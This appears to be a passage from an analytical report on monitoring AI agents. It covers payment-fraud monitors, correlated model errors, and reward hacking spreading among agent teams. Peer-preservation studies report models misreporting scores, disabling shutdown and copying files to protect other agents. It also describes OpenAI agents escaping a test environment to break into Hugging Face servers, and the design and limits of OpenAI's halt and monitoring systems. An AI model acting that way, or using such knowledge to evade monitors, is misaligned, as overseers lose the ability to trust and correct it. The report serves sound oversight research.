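The 11 blocked payments showed a different problem, which Zanolini examined in a follow-up. The invoice contained a stray line that looked like a trace of tampering, and Opus treated it as suspicious. When that line was present, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments, even though it reported that every field matched. The other three models rejected none.

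Because the two-record rule needs only two approvals, most correct payments can still go through despite this caution. Suppose a rule engine checks the vendor record and approves all correct payments, while two models, one reading the invoice and the other the portal, each independently refuse 30% of them. A correct payment fails only if both models refuse it, so 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of correct payments go through. If all three monitors had to approve, only 0.7², or 49%, would go through.

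With Opus and Astra, neither the two-record rule nor a simple majority made any mistakes on the test attacks. When DeepSeek alone read all three records, every rule that stopped the frauds also blocked at least 34.5% of correct payments. Counting records instead of votes matters most when planted notes can mislead some monitors but not others. A company that can afford three models that resist such notes gains mainly from giving them different records.

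### When two records are really one

The two-record rule assumes that forging one record leaves the others intact. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, account for shared origins by counting the fewest organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. If a country's sanctions list copies the United Nations list, corrupting the UN list removes the evidence from both, so the two count as one.

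Independent evidence was scarce in the cases studied. Of 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, about three-quarters were listed on the authority of a single body, and about 15% on the authority of three or more. None of the 450 software packages examined had three independent records of its origin.

Pandey and colleagues also prove how many independent records a company needs. If an attacker can corrupt up to k of them, the company needs more than 2k to establish the correct value, so three records can withstand one forgery and five can withstand two. A company that refuses to pay whenever the records disagree needs only one uncorrupted record to avoid a wrong payment, but any single forgery then blocks a correct payment.

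Zanolini designed his three records to be independent, but a company's records may not be. The supplier controls both the invoice and the portal, so an intruder in the supplier's systems might alter both. The vendor record also fails as an independent check if an employee copied its bank details from a forged invoice. The invoice and the vendor record would then agree, and the rule would send the money to the criminal. The purchasing agent must not be able to edit the vendor record, because it could then create the evidence used to approve its own payment.

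A company usually has only one source for a supplier's bank account, so Pandey and colleagues do not count records for it. Instead, they require the account to match the supplier's name at the bank and to appear on a list that the company drew up when it took the supplier on. They check the amount against the order that the company authorised. The method assumes that the list and the bank's register are correct, so an error in either weakens these protections.

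### Payments that match but should not exist

Zanolini's percentages come from one synthetic task with fictional vendors, and he does not expect the exact figures to apply elsewhere. He expects the approach to suit other actions that a monitor can check against records outside the requester's control, such as refunds, address changes and access grants. He is less sure about actions that require judgement, which he has not tested.

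His monitors also depend on the request being legitimate. If a dishonest employee asks the agent to pay an accomplice who is already a registered vendor, the invoice, the vendor record and the portal will all match. Every monitor will approve, and by the test's definition each will be right. The same can happen if the agent pays a genuine bill twice. Like the justification, the request is an input that all the monitors share, but they cannot do without it because they compare the payment with it.

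The accountants' three-way match covers part of this gap with two records that were missing from the experiment. The purchase order shows that someone authorised the purchase, and the goods receipt shows that something arrived. An employee who wanted to pay an accomplice would then need help from whoever approves the order and whoever signs for the goods. Zanolini suggests adding monitors that read purchase orders but has not tried it. GAO recommends unique invoice numbers, which help catch duplicate payments, and more than one level of approval for riskier transactions.

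## Monitors built from the same models as the agent

Three monitors can each read a different record and still run on the same model as the purchasing agent they check. Separate records protect them from a forged invoice, but not from a mistake the model makes regardless of what it reads. If the model also tends to excuse work that resembles its own, the monitors lack independent incentives as well.

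### What incentives mean for a model

A developer trains a model partly by rewarding some outputs over others, and the resulting tendencies are the closest thing a model has to incentives. They are separate from the financial interests of the people who sell or choose the model. In this sense, a monitor shares an agent's incentives if it tends to let through faults it can recognise.

This can happen in several ways. If a developer rewarded both models whenever their code passed an automated test, both may treat a passed test as success even when the code passes by a trick. A company that tells its agent and its monitor to get every supplier paid by Friday gives both a reason to overlook a missing receipt. A model may also have learned to favour text that resembles its own.

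Shared training data causes a different problem from leniency. If both models learned the same wrong tax rule, the monitor will approve the agent's wrong payment because it makes the same mistake. Models from one developer are likely to share data, rewards and training methods, but a buyer cannot tell from the developer's name alone which of these two problems to expect.

Models can show a preference for leniency without any payment. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that most models chose an AI monitor over a human one when researchers let them pick. The models explained that the AI monitor was more efficient and less of a burden on people. But when they could also choose between junior, senior and lead human monitors, they switched between the AI and the junior and rarely chose anyone stricter. That pattern fits a preference for the most lenient monitor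 better than it fits their explanations.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers studied shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

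Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on each. Six versions never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the tests. Given how often each version failed, there would have been only about 126 such tests if the failures were independent.

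About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since the ones Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to make the same error.

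A majority vote among all 27 versions would still have been right every time, because no more than eight failed on any test. But few projects could afford even three versions, and two out of three may share a fault. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracy.

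Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again. How much reliability they gain depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

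Agreement of this kind matters when a monitor checks an answer by working out its own. Suppose the agent gets 100 questions wrong, and the monitor would get 40 of those wrong too. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 40, the monitor approves 24 of the agent's mistakes. If they choose the same wrong answer on only a third, it approves about 13 and objects to the other 27, but only because its own wrong answer is different.

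Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed about 13 points more often, regardless of who made them. A company that buys the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get less diversity than it expects, even if the models come from different makers.

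Studies from 2026 also find that choosing a model from a different developer helps only a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models. On a mixed set of benchmarks, it was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and reports no distinguishable difference in error correlation between related and unrelated models. The overall correlation was about 0.65.

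Errors can be highly correlated even between models from different leading developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures are based on the size and direction of errors, whereas Chen's are based on whether answers were right or wrong, so they do not show that models are more alike in forecasting than in other work.

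With three or more monitors, correlations between pairs are not enough to predict how often all of them fail. Imagine four bad payments, numbered 1 to 4, and three monitors that each miss two of them:

| | Monitor A misses | Monitor B misses | Monitor C misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None |
| Group two | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |

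In both groups, every pair of monitors shares exactly one miss, the number expected by chance. But together the monitors in group one stop every payment, while those in group two let one through.

Chen found that real models behave more like group two. He gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number. Multiple-choice tests may also hide shared failures, because some models will guess correctly. When Chen asked difficult science questions without listing answers, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

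Extra judges also add less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. He took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

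The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of sentences that people disagreed about, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

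### Judges that favour similar models

Besides making the same mistakes as an agent, a monitor might prefer work that resembles its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this preference in judges, which are models that score other models' answers. They began with a measure of similarity that removes the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

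similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. For two equally accurate models, this number equals the correlation r in the joint-miss formula from the beginning of this report. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

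Nine judges then graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was generally weaker for larger judges. They point out that this doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores. They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

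Shared mistakes can produce the same pattern without any preference. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake. This method overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models, which lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong.

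Much of the apparent bias of judges towards their own answers may also come from uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran the experiments of four well-known papers. For questions that a judge had answered badly, it compared the judge's votes for its own answer with the judge's votes for equally bad answers from other models. A judge that is unsure may vote for either. This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some bias remained, but half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant result.

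The way a company sets up a monitor may matter as much as the model it uses. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models reported fewer risky or incorrect actions in coding and tool use when each action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a monitor that the same model had produced the action did not have this effect by itself.

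An agent that proposes a payment should therefore not check it in the same conversation. The same model can check the payment in a new conversation, which takes little effort to open. Khullar and colleagues add that developers often test monitors on prepared examples, which makes a monitor look more reliable than it is when it reviews its own actions.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Two models can also start to behave alike because one sees the other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

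Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which the system labelled each submission accepted or rejected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An accepted cheat may show an agent both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that was labelled as accepted. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share fell to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still used the method.

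Cheating also spread where there were no labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Neighbours may not have caused all of this gap, because Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network, and some problems may have led whole neighbourhoods to cheat. When the networks moved on to another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

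In one of the experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one cheat out of 172. Although the reviewer was the same model as the workers, their shared training did not stop it from recognising an obvious violation. But 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although nearly all of them saw it labelled as rejected. A monitor can therefore catch a fault and still fail to protect the team if everyone can read what it caught. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record but has not tested this.

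Vaid's agents were workers, so the experiments do not show what happens to a monitor that watches its team cheat. Such a monitor could plausibly come to accept the cheating if it learns what is normal from the team's record. Suppose a purchasing agent splits a $12,000 order into three payments to stay under a $5,000 limit, and all three are approved. A monitor that uses the payment history as a guide may then pass the next split order as well.

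A company can reduce this danger by having the monitor judge each payment against the written rule, in a new conversation and without the team's history. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that started with an empty record.

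The monitor should also judge an action before the system marks it as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already marked as accepted.

Most of this evidence comes from one OpenAI model (16,129 of the 20,111 agents), and all of it comes from programming problems with a faulty test. The other OpenAI models Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

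### Reporting or shielding another model

An agent that sees a teammate cheat can also report it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents running on seven models into 420 teams and gave them similar impossible tasks. In each team, a scripted teammate admitted to cheating, said it had reported the faulty test, or stayed silent.

The teammate's message had a modest effect on average. 63% of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 66% with a cheating one and 56% with an honest one. Much of the difference came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose cheating rate was 78% with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. Some agents that copied the cheating teammate called the practice "the team norm".

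Nobody had asked the agents to report one another, but two Claude models told the user about the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports. The other five models did so in 0% to 20%. Agents reported the cheating about as often when told that a human auditor would review the team's chat (31%) as when not told (29%).

These low rates may have causes other than the five models protecting a teammate. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, submitted its work without reading the message. The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. Most agents running on the other models had cheated in the same way as the teammate, so a candid report would have drawn attention to their own conduct.

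Other experiments put a model in the role of monitor and gave it a reason to be lenient. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one task, a model scored 20 answers from another AI agent. The answers were bad enough to fail, but a low score would lead to that agent's shutdown. All eight models sometimes acted to protect the other agent, by misreporting its results, disabling the shutdown or copying its files to another server. In some conditions they did so up to 99% of the time.

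The instructions did not mention protecting anyone. The models learned only about their past dealings with the other agent, and they protected it more often when it had been cooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models graded accurately when they believed people were watching but altered the scores when they did not. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) explains that the research group uses "peer-preservation" only to describe this behaviour and does not claim that the models are conscious or have genuine intentions.

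A separate team repeated some of the tests on five of the models, and *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports an effect in the same direction in most of them. The size of the effect was less consistent, and for Gemini 3 Flash it differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The team also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the employee about as much as the AI agent, which suggests they are generally reluctant to harm a colleague rather than especially loyal to other AI.

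This reluctance resembles the way Cyrus the Younger's hospitality won over visitors from the Persian court. A company could try to limit the reluctance by showing the monitor the payment and the rule but not the agent's name, its record of cooperation or the consequences of a bad score. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. The company can see a refusal and assign another monitor, but it may never discover a false score.

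### A more capable monitor or a more different one

The most capable monitor available may belong to the same model family as the agent. If a company buys a weaker monitor from another developer instead, that monitor will miss faults the stronger one would have caught.

Several studies support this objection. In two of Kohli's three tests, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel of nine, by 84% to 78% and by 91% to 89%. In the third, they were about equal. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best model was right 90.5% of the time, while a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Chen found that combining models rarely beat using the best one.

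All these comparisons involve combining answers, and when models vote, weaker ones can outvote the best one. A monitor that can halt the agent does not need a majority. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the law questions, so a rule that let any of them object would have exposed nearly every wrong answer, but it would also have raised a great many false alarms.

Chen's correlations show roughly what is at stake if a company can have only one monitor. Suppose the agent gets a fraction p of its decisions wrong, and the monitor checks each by making the decision itself, with an error rate of q. If the monitor objects unless it makes the same error, and the two always err in the same way when both are wrong, the joint-miss formula, adapted to two different error rates, gives the share of decisions that are wrong and get through:

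both wrong = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

For an agent that gets 10% of its decisions wrong, the results are as follows.

| Monitor | Correlation r | Monitor's error rate | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.528 | 10% | 5.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 0.459 | 10% | 5.1% |
| Different family, slightly weaker | 0.459 | 12.3% | 5.8% |
| Different family, much weaker | 0.459 | 20% | 7.5% |

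A monitor from a different model family loses its advantage once its error rate reaches 12.3%, or 10.8% with the correlations from Chen's harder benchmark. A company should therefore prefer a monitor from a different developer when the options are about equally good, but should not accept a clearly weaker one for diversity.

This conclusion applies to unintentional mistakes on test questions. If an agent deliberately hides its faults and related models tend to excuse them, the correlation on those faults could be much higher than 0.53, and a weaker, unrelated model could be the better monitor.

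There is some evidence that a weaker model can contribute if it is different enough. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, and the larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5% on average. They gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. But these experiments used the smaller model as a teacher, so the results may not apply to monitoring.

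A direct test would have each monitor check agents from its own family and from others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) sets up this kind of comparison, with models checking their own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated ones. Some invented figures show how to read the results:

| | Faults missed in agent A's work | Faults missed in agent B's work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor from A's family | 12% | 8% |
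| Monitor from B's family | 15% | 13% |

Both monitors miss more of agent A's faults than of the other agent's, which suggests that A's faults are harder to find. The difference is 4 points for the monitor from A's family and 2 points for the other monitor. The extra 2 points are evidence that monitors overlook more faults in agents from their own family. A company that uses agent A should still choose the monitor from A's family, because it misses 12% of A's faults and the other monitor misses 15%.

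For a fair comparison, the researchers should give both monitors the same records and instructions and set them to raise false alarms equally often. Given what Khullar and colleagues found about prepared examples, the faults should come from the agents' own work and include some that the agents tried to conceal. A company that can afford both monitors would also want to know what share of the faults both miss.

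## OpenAI in 2026: halting its models and reporting to outsiders

A company that develops its own models can watch them more closely than any customer, because it controls the computers they run on. It can inspect a model's internal activity and cut off its output without asking a vendor. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused the training of some of its models over safety, and it built a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom was its technical contact with an outside investigator.

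In these events OpenAI is the principal of its models and needs monitors that report the models' misbehaviour to it. But to customers, governments and the public, the company is more like an agent, as the factories in Gujarat were to the regulator. These outsiders rely on OpenAI's account of its models and bear some of the harm if that account is wrong.

### Two pauses in training

The first incident of the summer involved a model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model, and it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company withdrew access, added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards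 caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor.

This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may then let the model continue. The user knows the task well and can recognise a false alarm, but also wants the task finished and so has a reason to overrule the monitor.

In July OpenAI revealed a more serious incident. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), a group of OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information for a task. OpenAI stopped the research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job which could safely resume.

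On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had gone further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. By the time of the announcement the two weeks were over, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

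The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited internet access. Ruiz reported in the newsletter article *Did OpenAI lose control?* that agents had probed government websites. The August measures had therefore not been enough, although OpenAI had said at the time that it had only started to put some of them in place.

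### How the halt system works

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the safeguards that followed. They cover three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. Frontier models, the most capable ones, now train without live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test this containment to find weaknesses before a model in training exploits them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

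The central halt system is called Control Room, and OpenAI announced it on 9 November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
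3. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The model cannot prevent the halt by refusing to cooperate, because it produces nothing without that software. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them with Control Room at every request. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

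If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, so an attacker who disabled it would stop the models. A Persian garrison commander was in a weaker position because he depended on the satrap to feed his men.

Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but it cannot undo what the model has already done, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Its coverage is slightly unclear, because OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system connected to every research job that runs a model, while 凤凰网 reports that it covers all frontier research and is still being extended to other research. OpenAI has separate emergency procedures for the models it offers to the public.

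A fast halt also depends on a fast decision. Under the rules it published in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job. At the slowest pace that meets these targets, the process takes just over an hour, and the 35-second halt accounts for about 1% of it. OpenAI would gain far more from quicker detection than from an instant halt, at least when people make the decision.

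The 30-minute rule is better designed than the rule for the long-running model because doubt leads to a pause and three teams receive the alarm instead of one user. But the research team has an interest in continuing, and the August announcement does not explain what happens if it disagrees with the other two teams.

### Who can overrule each safeguard

OpenAI has published much more about how its safeguards work than about who controls them.

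| Safeguard | Who operates it | Who receives the findings | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without live internet access | OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
| Tests of the containment | OpenAI's strongest models | Not public | Not public |
| Monitoring and Control Room | OpenAI's monitoring models and staff | The safety, security and research teams, for the most serious alerts | The same teams, if they establish a false alarm. Who can lift a halt is not public |
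| Safety documents for training runs | OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
| Review before wider use | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The leadership and the board |

The safety documents are the newest of these arrangements. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Writing such a document forces developers to state their evidence, but how well it works as a check depends on whether a reader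 with no stake in the training run can reject it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the best public description of how the company reviews models before release. The company records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The framework refers readers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for further detail. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision and the board may reverse it.

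The framework does not require OpenAI to consult outsiders before releasing a model. OpenAI "may" ask independent evaluators for help, and it uses the advice of external experts "as available and appropriate". An evaluator who objected to a release therefore could not block it under the framework.

### What the internal monitors found

The most detailed figures concern coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of these agents' work sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the monitor. Two internal teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents, reviewed these conversations. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden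 plan.

A low number of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed their faults. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Employees are a useful comparison because they do not rely on the monitor's judgement.

How much this proves depends on how many incidents employees reported. A monitor that misses a quarter of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching all of them if there were ten (0.75¹⁰), but almost no chance if there were a hundred. Employees also can report only what they notice. An agent that hid a fault well enough to deceive the person using it might deceive the monitor too, and neither would report it.

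The figures also cover only one kind of work. OpenAI acknowledged in August that, until the summer, its monitoring concentrated on models in internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover all training and other jobs in which models used tools. The company has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model, and for all tool use by Astra.

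The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the monitoring's total computing use or its full coverage.

In the expanded system, simple detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more capable and expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026, version of 29 October) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response.

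The detectors make the monitor's information more independent of the agent, because an agent does not write its internal activity for anyone to read. But the investigators see only what the detectors pass on, so they cannot catch what the detectors miss. If the detectors notice 90% of bad actions and the investigators recognise 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%, which is less than the detectors find alone, though the investigators reduce false alarms. OpenAI also audits samples of its current internal traffic and runs simulated attacks, which can expose faults that the detectors overlook.

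### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI also asked METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, was METR's technical point of contact, and that his colleague Mikita Balesni worked on the company's own investigation.

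On 1 October, the day the second pause ended, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed both men and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The three published a letter about it on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals publicly the next day.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specifics. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and it did not connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It added that its work requires a high degree of trust.

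The researchers deny mishandling information, and each gives a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not finish removing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. His work included dealing with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

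The letter also denies that the three had leaked concerns about monitoring Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site that published an article on the subject on 1 September. The three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has good reasons to limit what its staff share, even with a trusted evaluator, because details of an unreleased model or a security weakness could help competitors and attackers. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to send, but outsiders cannot judge whether Korbak did without knowing what the rule said and how he allegedly broke it. The different reasons that Korbak and Wang report are consistent with OpenAI's description of several violations, but also with a company that wanted to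 remove three people and found a separate ground for each.

The dismissals may discourage other staff whichever account is true. An employee who takes over the work with METR without knowing what Korbak did wrong has a reason to share as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing its rules for communicating with evaluators, without discussing any individual.

In a proposal reported on 1 December, OpenAI called for developers to adopt shared safety checks before building more capable models. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, one of the letter's two main subjects. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. The proposal also does not settle the dispute over the dismissals.

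### Reporting lines that end inside the company

OpenAI has strong power to halt its research models. Its monitors also have good information because they can inspect activity that an agent does not write for them, although monitors built from related models may share blind spots. It is harder to establish that their incentives are independent, since monitors, responders and reviewers all belong to a company that falls behind its competitors when it stops training. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own when OpenAI announced its August pause.

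The two pauses are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept that loss. They are weaker evidence that it would do so over a fault that nobody outside would discover. The break-in at Hugging Face affected another company, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. A fault that stayed inside OpenAI's own research systems would be a harder test of the reporting lines.

Few of these reporting lines are separate within the company. In August OpenAI denied a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Korbak says the head of safety also told him that the company no longer trusted him.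 According to The Next Web, OpenAI placed its safety work inside the research organisation in mid-2026. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model probably learn about problems sooner, but the two groups also share a superior whose job is to advance the research.

The board offers some protection. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this as the most important of 20 concessions. Because directors must set profit aside in these decisions, their incentives are as close to independent as anyone's in the company. But directors who depend on managers for information can act only on what those managers tell them.

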